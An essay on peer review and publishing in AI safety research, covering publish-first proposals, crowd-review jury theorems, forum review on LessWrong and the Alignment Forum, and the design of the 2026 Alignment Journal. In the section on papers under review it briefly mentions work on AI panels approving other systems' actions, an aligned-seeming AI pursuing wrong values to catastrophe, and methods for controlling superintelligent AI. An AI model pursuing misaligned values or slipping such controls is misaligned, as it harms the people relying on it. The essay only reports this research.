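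Advocates of publishing first reply partly that peer review is a weaker sign of quality than people think. Many peer-reviewed findings have failed to replicate, and companies have used the prestige of peer-reviewed studies to mislead the public. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* argues that journal reviewers rarely prioritize checking accuracy, and that journals don't usually require authors to report enough for reviewers to check it.

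Journals could also still certify papers after publication. Certification might come months or years later, but by then many more people would have had a chance to object. This would work well for readers who can wait, but a journalist writing on the day a paper appears, or an official dealing with an emergency, would have no certification to look for. Heesen and Bright suggest studying what has happened in the parts of mathematics and physics that already publish first. Those fields may be a misleading guide, because governments rarely have to act quickly on a new theorem, whereas a forecast of an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI system could influence policy almost at once.

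### The Matthew effect

The other problem is the Matthew effect, the tendency for prominent authors to get more attention and credit than others for equal work. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968, in a passage that Palan quotes in *What's in a name?*, and named it after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

Journals may hold this effect back. If a leading journal accepts a paper by an unknown doctoral student, it will reach people who would never have opened it on a personal website. If journals stopped choosing papers before publication, readers facing thousands of new papers might pick the names they knew. Fame also affects citations, since people cite what others have already cited. To that extent, long-run credit measures fame as well as worth, and Heesen and Bright acknowledge that this threatens their reason for preferring long-run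 credit.

They reply that a researcher who finds a good idea in a neglected paper can build on it before rivals notice, so the reward for searching grows as neglect gets worse. But they don't think this incentive is enough, because funding follows recognition, and researchers who go unnoticed may never get the resources to show what they can do. Editors could therefore ask people to review newly published papers, so that each paper gets at least a few readers.

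They also suspect that prepublication review already favours famous authors. LSE's *Sunlight not shadows* (2022) notes that reviewers in small fields are especially likely to identify the authors, which makes anonymity a weaker remedy in a field like AI safety. A journal's name can still help unknown authors by attracting readers, even if every referee knew who wrote the paper. Evidence on whether a prestigious affiliation helps an author more during review or after publication would settle the matter, but Heesen and Bright know of none.

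### Rowbottom's three objections

In *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom accepts, for the sake of argument, that the two systems should be judged by how well they produce knowledge. He objects that Heesen and Bright's comparison leaves out what it would take to switch systems, some ways in which prepublication review may prevent bias, and the harm that might come from authors publishing more papers.

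The dominance argument fails because the change would take time from research. Universities would have to rewrite their promotion rules, and somebody would have to build and police the rating systems. That earns a one for keeping review, and dominance requires that there be none, however small. Supporters of abolition would therefore have to weight the rows and show that the gains are larger than this loss. They may well be able to, since the loss would come once and the gains would continue.

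For AI safety, this objection supports publishing first. The field already does so, and would face the burden of change if it moved to conventional journals.

Rowbottom's objection about bias is harder to assess. A referee who doesn't know who wrote a paper can't favour a friend, whereas the first people to comment on a public paper usually see the author's name. An archive could hide names for the first few weeks, which would keep some of this protection but delay the credit. There is so little evidence on how well anonymity works that this seems to be another point on which neither side clearly wins.

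Heesen and Bright can answer the objection about the number of papers by saying that a persistent author already gets almost anything published somewhere. That weakens the objection, but abolishing pre-publication review would also weaken author screening, because authors would have less reason to hold back a weak paper if they only had to post it. Times Higher Education's *Yes, peer review sucks, attention economy hellscapes would be worse* predicts a "discoverability nightmare" if researchers simply replaced journals with today's preprint archives. It recommends public ratings and comments, which Heesen and Bright also want.

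The psychologist Adam Mastroianni is less worried. In *The dance of the naked emperors* he calls science a strong-link problem, meaning that its progress depends on its best work and hardly at all on its worst. He thinks readers learn to ignore bad papers, as they ignore junk mail. This is plausible for specialists, who can recognise bad work in their own subject. But bad papers can matter a good deal when officials read them, because an official who can't tell a careful forecast from a careless one may act on the careless one.

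Even without dominance, there is a reasonable case that publishing first would do more good than harm, at least in fields where most readers are specialists. That case depends on how one weighs quick access for experts against guidance for everyone else. Heesen and Bright hope for at least a more experimental attitude to peer review, and Aczel and colleagues conclude that a fair assessment would need much better data than now exist.

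### The jury theorem

Heesen and Bright at first counted sorting neither for nor against abolition. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (2022), they and a third philosopher, Marcus Arvan, argued that it should count in favour, because a large, open crowd of reviewers would judge papers more accurately than the two or three a journal selects.

They start from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a jury that decides by majority vote on a question with a right answer. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes are independent, so that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. As the jury grows, that probability approaches certainty.

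Suppose that three reviewers vote on whether a paper is good and that each is right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. In general, for an odd number n of reviewers who are each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

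P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of n.

| Number of reviewers | Majority right if each is right with probability 0.6 | Majority right if each is right with probability 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

If reviewers are slightly worse than chance, adding more of them makes the verdict worse. Arvan and colleagues therefore have to assume that reviewers are better than chance and that they share a rough notion of what makes a paper good, since otherwise there is no right answer to vote on. They think defenders of journals must accept both assumptions too. If reviewers were no better than chance, a journal could do as well by drawing lots, and if they had no common standard, other readers would learn nothing from their approval.

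Real reviewers say more than yes or no, so the paper extends the result to numerical scores. Suppose each reviewer's score equals the true quality of the reviewed work plus a random error, and the errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. The average of n independent scores then has variance σ²/n. If a single score is typically off by 2 points, the average of three scores is typically off by about 1.2, and the average of 25 by 0.4. The paper also considers the case where each reviewer has a bias, for example toward ambitious or cautious claims. These biases cancel out in a large group if they are independent and equally likely to go either way.

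### Whether a crowd would bring more reviews

The theorem helps the case for crowds only if papers get more reviews. Arvan and colleagues have a good argument that papers could, without anyone doing more reviewing. A paper that two journals reject and a third accepts may have collected six reports, but the last editor normally sees only two. If the reports were public, readers would have all six. A criticism of the first version may not apply to the third, so Arvan and colleagues propose attaching each review to a particular version and asking reviewers whether their reviews still apply.

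Publishing first would also depend on academics being willing to review papers afterwards. Arvan and colleagues expect academics to feel a duty to comment in public, as many now feel a duty to referee. *In praise of the referee* (2012) favours postpublication review but says this sense of duty would be difficult to create. A 2006 trial by the journal *Nature*, which invited open commentary on submitted papers, provides some evidence for that worry. Boldt (2010) reports that researchers liked the idea in general but that participation was disappointing.

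Arvan and colleagues give two preprints as examples of open discussion working. In 2007, a physicist without an academic post claimed to have found a theory of everything, and physicists discussed it on blogs until they agreed that it was flawed. In 2012, a well-known mathematician posted about 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and others worked through them looking for gaps. These examples show that many people will work hard to check a spectacular claim, but most papers don't make one.

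The average number of reviews per paper can hide this unevenness. Suppose ten papers each get three journal reviewers who are right with probability 0.6, so that the majority verdict on each paper is right with probability 0.65. A crowd instead gives 25 reviews to each of two exciting papers, one review to each of four others, and none to the remaining four, so readers can only guess whether those four are sound. The average rises from 3 reviews per paper to 5.4, but the average probability of a correct verdict drops to 0.61. Most of the reviews of the two popular papers would have improved accuracy more if they had gone to the ignored ones.

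*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) suggests that crowds do behave this way. It examined critical letters, in which scientists object to published papers, as the nearest existing equivalent of postpublication review. The letters concentrated on high-impact papers and few readers saw them, and the study suggests that they may even be a best case for such review. Heesen and Bright suggest that editors could ask for reviews of neglected papers, which would help but would also bring back much of the work that editors do now.

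### Competence and correlated errors

Journals might make up for having fewer reviewers by having better ones. Three specialists who are each right with probability 0.75 reach the right majority verdict with probability 0.84, about the same as a crowd of 25 who are each right with probability 0.6. Arvan and colleagues agree that clear evidence of better judgement among journal reviewers would defeat their main argument, but they have found none. They suspect that established specialists favour familiar ideas, and note that leading economics journals rejected several papers that later became classics. As a fallback, they would give more weight to better reviewers' scores, but identifying those reviewers is hard without ground truth.

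Amateurs can contribute. In 1998 the journal *Pediatrics* began accepting online letters, which it called "post-publication peer-review", and one from a grocery store clerk corrected a paper's statistics. But The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post-publication peer review* (2012) reports that the person who launched the scheme later decided that the name had been marketing and that the submissions were simply letters.

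Correlated errors are a bigger problem for the theorem. If 25 people read the first review and copy its verdict, the crowd is right with probability 0.6, no more often than the first reviewer alone and less often than the majority of three independent reviewers. Partial copying also reduces accuracy. When the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 25 reviewers are as accurate as about three independent ones, and a crowd of any size is less accurate than four. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 25 reviewers to the equivalent of about eleven.

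Arvan and colleagues reply that academics like to disagree, and that people can influence one another without losing their independence as long as they add some judgement of their own. They also cite experiments in which researchers predicted whether published findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. Researchers who traded on a prediction market, and so could see what others thought, did at least as well as those who answered a survey alone. This is encouraging, but traders in such a market make money by being right when the crowd is wrong, and the repeated study eventually shows who was right, neither of which is true of votes on a forum post about the risks of future AI.

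Reviewers can also make the same mistake without reading each other's reviews. Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, models a scientific community whose established members favour work consistent with their own. As the jury of reviewers grows, the probability that it will publish a revolutionary idea falls toward zero. Suppose that each reviewer would approve such a paper with probability 0.3. The probability that a majority approves it is then about 0.22 with three reviewers and 0.02 with 25. An unconventional author therefore benefits from the unreliability of small juries. If five journals each used three reviewers and decided independently, an author who tried them in turn would have about a 70 percent chance of being accepted by at least one.

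Heesen and Bright's proposal avoids part of this problem because no jury could block the paper's publication. The paper could still get a low score, though, which would make it harder to find on a site that works like Reddit.

A hostile group could also organise its members to mark a paper down. Arvan and colleagues still want anyone to be able to review anything. For protection, they would show the median score next to the average, because the median changes little unless about half the votes are dishonest. They would also show separately the scores from recognised experts, with between twenty and a hundred experts in each subfield. Readers who saw a large gap between the experts' scores and the crowd's would know that something was wrong, but not whether a group had organised its votes or the experts shared a blind spot. Arvan and colleagues suggest a trial in one subfield to compare the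 ratings with later citations. But if readers could see the ratings, highly rated papers would get more readers and therefore more citations, whether or not they were better.

### Forums in place of journals

AI safety researchers were already running something like this system. In 2017 Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, an influential theory of rational choice, published *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* on LessWrong. Defenders of journals had told Dai that without review, researchers would be overwhelmed by work from cranks and incompetents. Dai answered from experience on LessWrong, where Dai judged posts in familiar subjects directly and used votes and comments to decide which others deserved attention.

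Dai saw two advantages. Every specialist can see all the work in the field, so only one of them needs to notice a promising idea and point it out to the rest. Comments are also public, so people who make careless ones damage their own reputations, a risk anonymous referees don't face. Thorstad defends anonymity because he thinks it lets referees be honest about powerful authors, and both effects are probably real.

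The idea that one enthusiast is enough differs from the jury theorem and deals better with Muller's problem. If each of 25 specialists has a one in five chance of seeing the merit of an unusual paper, the chance that at least one will see it is over 99 percent. But the same rule also helps bad papers. If each specialist has a one in ten chance of being taken in by a bad paper, that paper will find a supporter 93 percent of the time. A forum therefore also needs people who will read what the enthusiasts recommend and say when they are wrong.

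Several people who replied to the post doubted that a forum would reliably have them. One said that academics had given up trying to sort out the cranks because it took so much effort. A suggested remedy was for busy academics to read only posts with many votes or with praise from people they trusted. This would save time, but it would make votes less independent and strengthen the Matthew effect. Another commenter described an article that two anonymous referees had greatly improved by finding important flaws. The journal had required them to look, and the author thought they might have ignored the article if it had simply appeared online.

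A prominent member of the site admitted to being discouraged whenever a post got no response, and thought that academic publication might attract researchers who wanted recognition. Dai agreed, admitted to being motivated partly by status, and doubted that updateless decision theory would exist without the online forums where its ideas developed. When someone proposed that a funder award grants based on a mailing list's discussions, the reply was that online discussion probably works as well as it does because no money depends on it. If that is right, a forum may be good at filtering ideas and correcting errors partly because it doesn't give career credit, and researchers who need credit will have to get it elsewhere.

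The AI Alignment Forum's founders made a similar choice a year later. They wrote in their launch announcement that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that the internet had made a forum look more promising because it allowed faster and more comprehensive review. Only 50 to 100 invited members could post and comment, and they could promote good contributions from LessWrong, where anyone could take part. The forum also kept its own reputation scores. This arrangement is close to the panel of recognised experts that Arvan and colleagues later recommended, with a larger crowd outside it.

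The founders were surely right about speed, but the evidence on comprehensiveness is weaker. Shortly before the forum's third anniversary, *Welcome & FAQ!* reported about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by several hundred researchers, or four to five comments per post. Journals usually collect fewer reports than that on a paper, but a referee is supposed to assess the whole paper, while a comment may be a single sentence or the author's own reply. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that authors whose work appears only on arXiv or the forum can find it very hard to get deep feedback.

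## Established venues or a new journal for AI alignment

The researcher who complained about shallow feedback proposed on the AI Alignment Forum in 2021 that the field start a Journal of AI Alignment. Several colleagues replied that it should not, or not yet, and the plan went no further. In 2026 a different group launched the Alignment Journal, which now accepts submissions from anyone. Its founders have published their rules in some detail, so readers can check which of the 2021 objections still apply.

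### The 2021 proposal

Some of the field's best-known work suited no existing venue. The proposer's examples were *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Logical Induction*, which describes how a reasoner with limited time could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference would mostly ask what such a paper did for machine learning in the short term. Careful criticism took place in private online documents that authors shared with colleagues. Other readers could not see it, and could at best use the names in a paper's acknowledgements to guess how much the paper had been checked. Newcomers often had nobody to share a draft with.

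The journal would have had editors from each of the large AI safety organisations, as well as a few independent researchers. The editors would have sent each paper to several reviewers, at least one from a different part of alignment research. Authors would have explained how their work helped to align AI, and attached a separate document on information hazards, the ways publishing the work could help someone do harm.

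The proposer wanted to publish the reviews with the papers and to drop reviewers' anonymity, because anonymity hardly works in a small field. By the end of their doctorate, the proposer could name most of the anonymous reviewers who knew enough to criticise a paper in depth. The proposer admitted that reviewers who sign may be too polite to reject a friend's bad paper, but thought that alignment researchers already criticised one another openly enough on the forum.

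The proposer also expected readers to worry about "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to publish for the sake of their careers. He or she replied that the main employers in alignment did not ask for publications, and that one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept its results private by default. This eases the worry, but it also means that publishing in the journal would have done little for researchers' careers.

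### Prestige, isolation and timing

The critic who replied most fully argued that a journal exists mainly to certify that work is good and, to a lesser extent, that its field deserves attention. Certification helps a field grow only if outsiders already respect the journal. In the critic's view, a safety paper at NeurIPS or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* raised the standing of AI safety, while a paper in *Futures* did not. A new journal would start at the level of *Futures* or lower.

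Another commenter cited as a precedent a journal devoted to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which had published some safety papers. The commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers for appearing there, and others recommend it as a last resort for work that no "real conference" would take. This is hearsay about one journal, but the two habits could easily reinforce each other. If authors send a journal only what other venues have rejected, readers learn to ignore it, and authors with good papers have even less reason to choose it.

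Meanwhile, conferences were becoming more receptive. Several had added keywords for AI safety, and about ten safety papers had appeared in prestigious venues over the previous year. Their authors would review under the same keywords the next time. By then, an author could expect reviewers to be neutral on average, or even vaguely sympathetic. A separate journal would presumably have drawn some papers, and therefore some future reviewers, away from these conferences.

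The same critic acknowledged that *Logical Induction* and *AI Safety via Debate*, a proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, were very hard to publish. Authors also felt some pressure to write more conventional papers. The critic disliked this but thought it worth accepting for a place in a prestigious discipline.

Others feared that a journal would isolate the field from mainstream AI research. One of these critics also argued that it would do little for safety researchers who wanted university posts, because narrow journals count for little on the usual measures of academic prestige, and that journal papers are often a year or more out of date when published. If there had to be a journal, the critic suggested an overlay journal, which reviews and lists papers that stay on arXiv.

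The proposer replied that computer scientists get jobs on the strength of conference papers and often publish longer versions in journals afterwards, so they would lose nothing if the new journal accepted those versions. One critic found this mostly convincing, but only for papers that a conference would accept. The proposer wanted the journal partly for papers that conferences would not accept, and researchers who wrote those would have only an unknown journal to put on their CVs.

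Few of the critics ruled out a journal permanently. The critic who replied most fully expected the balance to shift in favor of one in one and a half to three years. By then, conferences might be rejecting many excellent safety papers, or enough professors at leading universities might be working on safety to give a journal some standing.

### Whether review was the right remedy

One commenter thought the proposal confused the need for feedback with the need for review. Academic review is mainly quality control, so reviewers seldom do much more than judge whether a paper is good enough. The comments that advance a field are more often suggestions, for example that combining two researchers' methods might produce something new. These suggestions tend to come up in private documents, in forum threads and over coffee at conferences.

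Other researchers had similar experiences. A physicist recalled that the only useful comment a referee had ever given them was that one of their equations contained a typo. A researcher who had published in specialist journals on health security had received better comments from informal discussion of their AI safety ideas. The proposer accepted that a good private discussion was at least as useful as a review, but denied that most forum posts got anything comparable.

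People suggested several remedies that would take fewer resources. The proposer suggested that forum users earn a token for each review they wrote and spend it on a review of their own work. Another commenter suggested booking reviewers for a two-hour call to read and discuss the paper together, since they otherwise put the job off for weeks. A third wanted to raise money to pay reviewers. Two people preferred a textbook, which the proposer thought premature because researchers did not yet agree on the fundamentals.

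The most unusual objection was that the plan was paradoxical. Many researchers and donors in the field had chosen their topics because the topics were important and too few academics worked on them, since academia gave no credit for it. If a journal succeeded in getting academic credit for this work, the topics would no longer be neglected, and the same researchers and donors would move on to others.

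That may be true of people who choose topics because they are neglected, but not everyone does. Some people have to keep working on a subject after it becomes respectable, and they need jobs and readers. The paradox also concerns only academic credit. A reviewer who finds a gap in a proof helps its author, whether or not a university would count the paper.

### The founders' diagnosis

The founders of the Alignment Journal describe peer review as a public good that researchers have too little reason to provide. They want to publish work that deserves stricter review than a blog post gets but that a machine-learning conference would probably reject, for instance because it does not improve a benchmark score.

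Jess Riedel, Dan MacKinlay and colleagues set out the plans for the journal in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. Riedel, a physicist, and MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, are the managing editors. The founders' view of the existing venues is similar to the 2021 proposal's, but more detailed.

| Venue | What the founders value | What they find lacking |
|---|---|---|
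| Traditional journals | They cover many disciplines, from mathematics to philosophy | Often little knowledge of alignment; slow, expensive and conservative |
| Machine-learning conferences | Some strong safety papers; faster than journals | Too much weight on short-term capabilities; reviewers from a limited pool, rushed and weakly motivated |
| Workshops | Some high-quality alignment work | Poor filtering, costly to attend, no formal publication for a CV |
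| Preprints, company reports and forums | Very fast; a few papers get deep scrutiny | Little expert review for most papers, and no credit for those who provide it |

The founders give no figures for any of this, including how many good alignment papers the conferences reject, which the 2021 critic most wanted to know before anyone started a journal. They report only that people in foundational research commonly say their area is poorly served.

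They chose a journal over a conference so that papers could appear at any time of year and nobody would have to organise a meeting. They have less need to recruit reviewers from among their authors, as a conference does, because they hope to find many in neighbouring disciplines. Using reviewers from those disciplines is also their main answer to the worry about isolation.

### Editors and money

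Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who handles the paper much as an area chair does at a conference. The full board hears appeals. Seven advisers give strategic advice but do not normally handle papers. The advisers include Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI.

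A board like this partly answers the objection about prestige. The 2021 critic wanted to wait until enough professors at leading universities could lend their standing to a journal, and several now have. But a board's reputation mainly helps attract the first papers, and after that researchers will judge the journal by what it publishes.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added support, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, contributes in kind. Riedel thinks money from an AI company would not be worth the risk of real or apparent bias. The founders acknowledge that their donors will naturally influence the journal's development. Thorstad wanted a publisher outside the movement whose work it reviews, and a journal that depends on AI safety donors only partly meets that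 condition. However, its senior editors have authority over acceptance decisions and appointments to their board.

### What the journal will and will not consider

The editors consider a paper in scope if its main claim would still matter after any particular model, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) had disappeared. A theorem about what any reward-seeking system will do would qualify, but a report that one company's chatbot gives false answers 12 percent of the time would qualify only if it supported or challenged a more general claim. The editors would also like more negative results, such as counterexamples to a claimed guarantee or a well-understood failure to put an idea into mathematical form.

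They accept papers on three main criteria.

- **Correctness.** The claims must deserve belief. Proofs have to be valid, methods rigorous and arguments sound, and serious caveats must be as prominent as their seriousness requires, if necessary in the abstract.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve researchers' understanding of intelligent systems in a principled way. A better benchmark score is not usually enough. The work need not be strictly new, so a good synthesis or a translation of ideas from another field can qualify.
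- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper must be the most valuable thing to read now.

The value criterion excludes a sound paper that might be useful someday, but admits a specialised paper that is essential to a handful of people. This is close to Heesen and Bright's view that a paper's worth depends on who needs it, though editors still have to predict who will need each paper.

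Editors decline benchmark and dataset papers without sending them to reviewers. They do the same with tests of a model's capabilities that offer no theoretical advance, reports of findings about a model's internals that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis. For now, the journal is unlikely to review work on AI governance, the social effects of AI or the security of AI systems.

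These limits answer part of the objection that conferences already serve the field, because conferences will consider much of the work the journal declines. They also restrict the journal to one part of AI safety. A researcher who tests a company's latest model for dangerous behaviour will often have to publish elsewhere, and so will most people who study existential risk.

The limits also protect the journal's reputation. When asked whether the journal would publish very speculative philosophy, Riedel said that even a slight perception of "softness" could hurt a new technical journal, and that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. But he also said that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters. The journal's list of welcome subjects includes moral philosophy.

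The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That day, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published.

Three of the four fit the scope closely. One gives an exact mathematical condition for when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another system's actions even if no member is fully aligned. Another models how an AI system that passed its alignment training could still cause a catastrophe by pursuing slightly wrong values too hard. The third extends an earlier theorem, that any sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its environment, to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The fourth paper surveys the weaknesses of more than twenty methods for controlling superintelligent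 AI, and will show how much synthesis the editors require of a survey.

### Reviewer abstracts

Two or three experts may spend days reviewing a paper, but readers learn only that a journal accepted it. The founders consider this a waste, so their journal prints a "reviewer abstract" beside the authors' own abstract. In this short text, now called a review summary, a reviewer describes what the accepted paper does and its strengths and weaknesses.

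The founders tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on mathematical approaches to alignment, and the Alignment Journal has published three of the results as examples. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote one of them, for a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed. According to Herrmann, the paper defines a fair decision problem as one in which a way of deciding is rewarded or punished only for the decisions it leads to. A game that paid people for believing a particular theory, whatever they chose, would be unfair. Herrmann says the paper also proves that, in certain fair problems, an agent that follows updateless decision theory and trusts itself to take its own advice will never prefer to rewrite itself.

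Herrmann cautions that the formalism is dense, the theorems need strong assumptions, and readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, because the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts. Herrmann adds that the paper assumes copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate, and that it suits theories like Demski's better than their rivals, which makes it less useful for deciding between them. Herrmann recommends the paper to people interested in updateless decision theory or in how to evaluate decision theories in general.

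A decision theorist can tell from a reviewer abstract whether to spend an afternoon on the paper, which acceptance alone would not tell them. Reviewer abstracts therefore mainly help readers choose what to read. They also answer much of Heesen and Bright's complaint that readers learn very little from a paper's acceptance.

The ODYSSEY instructions asked reviewers not to give an overall verdict, and to describe a weakness exactly instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. This makes the reviews less useful for signalling to outsiders. A government official, for example, cannot judge whether an assumption about copies of an agent is too strong. For such readers, the founders plan awards, such as a paper of the year. They acknowledge that if the awards carry most of the prestige, editors will award it through a process that is less visible and harder to appeal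 than acceptance.

Authors do not have to agree with the reviewer abstract. They can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they cannot reach an agreement with the reviewers and editors. The founders feared quarrels over this at ODYSSEY but saw very few, which could mean that the abstracts were fair or that reviewers toned down their criticism to avoid disputes. In the published examples, the reviewers were frank. An anonymous reviewer described the main result of a paper co-written by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, now one of the journal's advisers, as a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known results. However, the founders chose these examples to show the idea at its best.

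### Volunteers as reviewers

When a paper passes the editors' first check, the Alignment Journal announces it publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or suggest someone else. Editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would any other reviewer's, and normally invite no more than one reviewer whom the authors suggested. *SciPost Physics*, a successful young physics journal, already lists its submissions and invites any researcher to send in a report.

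This should help most with error correction. Self-nomination lets in people the editor has never heard of, like the critics on LessWrong and Twitter who spotted what one author's journal reviewers had missed, while the editor still makes sure that somebody reads every paper. A request for reviewers also comes with a deadline and a fee, which suits researchers like the one who told the 2021 proposer that they went months without reading the forum and saw little point in commenting on old posts.

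Volunteers may include an author's friends and rivals. The founders think this causes no more bias than letting authors suggest their own reviewers, and probably much less. Volunteers may also be scarce. On the day submissions opened to everyone, the journal had filled three of the nine reviewer places across the four papers. It is far too early to draw a conclusion, but if places stay empty, editors will have to recruit reviewers in the usual way.

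Publicly announcing that a paper is under review also exposes failure, because anyone can notice if the paper never appears. Authors from fields where rejections stay private may dislike this enough not to submit. Several machine-learning conferences already make rejections public, and most comments the founders received on the announcement policy were favourable.

### Semi-confidential review

The 2021 proposal would have put the reviewer's name on every review. The Alignment Journal's April plan, which it called tentative, is a compromise. Reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous, and their discussion with the authors is confidential.

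If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default, and reviewers can sign the reviewer abstract. An editor can let a reviewer stay anonymous in unusual circumstances. If the editors reject the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors may publish the discussion, for example if they think it was unfair. Reviewers may also post a version of their own comments.

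Confidentiality is meant to help correct errors, since people criticise more honestly and concede mistakes more easily in private. This partly conflicts with publishing reviewers' names, which is meant to give them credit. A junior researcher who finds serious faults in a famous author's paper can expect to stay anonymous if the editors reject it, but not if they accept it over the researcher's objections. The protection that Thorstad values is therefore weakest for reviewers who fail to persuade the editor. The rule might even give a timid reviewer a reason to push for rejection. The founders have also noticed that an unfair reviewer could get a good paper rejected without anyone learning who it was.

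The journal does not hide authors' names. It requires authors to post a preprint under their own names first, and the founders think AI tools would make it easy to guess who wrote a paper anyway. This leaves the Matthew effect unchecked during review, but the preprint requirement largely addresses the 2021 objection that journals are slow. Riedel hopes to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month.

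The review is supposed to resemble a private forum thread more than an exchange of formal letters. Reviewers can ask the authors to clear up a misunderstanding before writing a report, and neither side has to wait for an editor to forward each message. This partly meets the request of the commenter who wanted feedback rather than review, since new ideas are more likely to come up in conversation. But the reviewers' main task is still to judge the paper, and nobody has shown that they will offer more suggestions than referees elsewhere.

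### Paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per paper. As a starting point, the founders proposed a base payment of $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices. The base payment doubles if an editor rates the review excellent. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week the report is submitted ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. The table shows the payments for a 20-page paper.

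| | Standard review, sent within three weeks | Excellent review, sent within two weeks, with the reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | none | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

On this scale, reviewers earn much more for quality than for speed. A reviewer who takes two extra weeks to turn a standard report into an excellent one loses $200 and gains $500. If one reviewer earned $1,500 and two others $600 each, the journal would pay $2,700 for the paper, close to the average of about $3,000 that the founders consider reasonable. They compare this average with the $50,000 to $200,000 cost of producing a typical research paper in the United States, including salaries. Reviewing would add 1.5 to 6 percent to that cost.

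Paying reviewers is meant to help correct errors by getting them to read more carefully and reply faster. The founders also hope pay will give researchers more reason to review, and would like some to spend up to a quarter of their working time reviewing.

The ODYSSEY trial used a simpler pay scale. Reviewers earned $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, with an extra $100 for the reviewer abstract. The average paper had two and a half reviews at about $300 each, so with the abstract it cost about $850. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors after the conference.

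The trial provides little evidence about whether pay works. It had no unpaid comparison group, and the conference deadline may explain why the first reports were prompt. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. However, the slow replies suggest paying for the whole discussion instead of the first report alone, and the founders cautiously drew that conclusion.

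They also list ways in which payment could backfire. People who would have reviewed out of duty may stop once reviewing is paid. In the standard example, a group of Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Reviewers may also suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports or to their friends. Scholars elsewhere may see the scheme as one more way for researchers to pocket donors' money, which would harm the journal's standing with the outsiders it most needs to convince.

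Some people cannot accept the payments, including many foreign students and most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories. They can have the money sent to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive. The founders are prepared to change or drop the payments if early results are bad.

The Unjournal, an older project, also pays evaluators to review research that is already public. It publishes their reports and ratings along with the authors' replies, but does not act as a journal. Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, has helped write the new journal's plans, so the founders can draw on some experience of paid reviewing beyond their own trial.

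### AI in the editorial process

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use AI as they like, because its founders think a ban would be impossible to enforce and probably unwise. The journal is also developing two tools of its own. One looks for checkable mistakes in new submissions and reports them to the editor. The other suggests reviewers, including people in neighbouring fields whom the editor would not have known, and the editor can quickly dismiss bad suggestions.

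The founders may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper for about $30. Reviewers would see it only after filing their own reports, so it could not affect their first judgement.

The best evidence the founders have found on such reports comes from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest leads in spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important. Models have improved since, but if that pattern holds, AI will help the journal most with its correctness criterion and least with insight and value, for which the editors will still need people.

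### What authors give up

Authors who publish in the journal cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. The founders want readers to find one definitive version of each paper, and they expect universities to respect the journal more because of this rule. They know it may deter authors, who must commit their paper to an unknown journal to get the reviewers' help.

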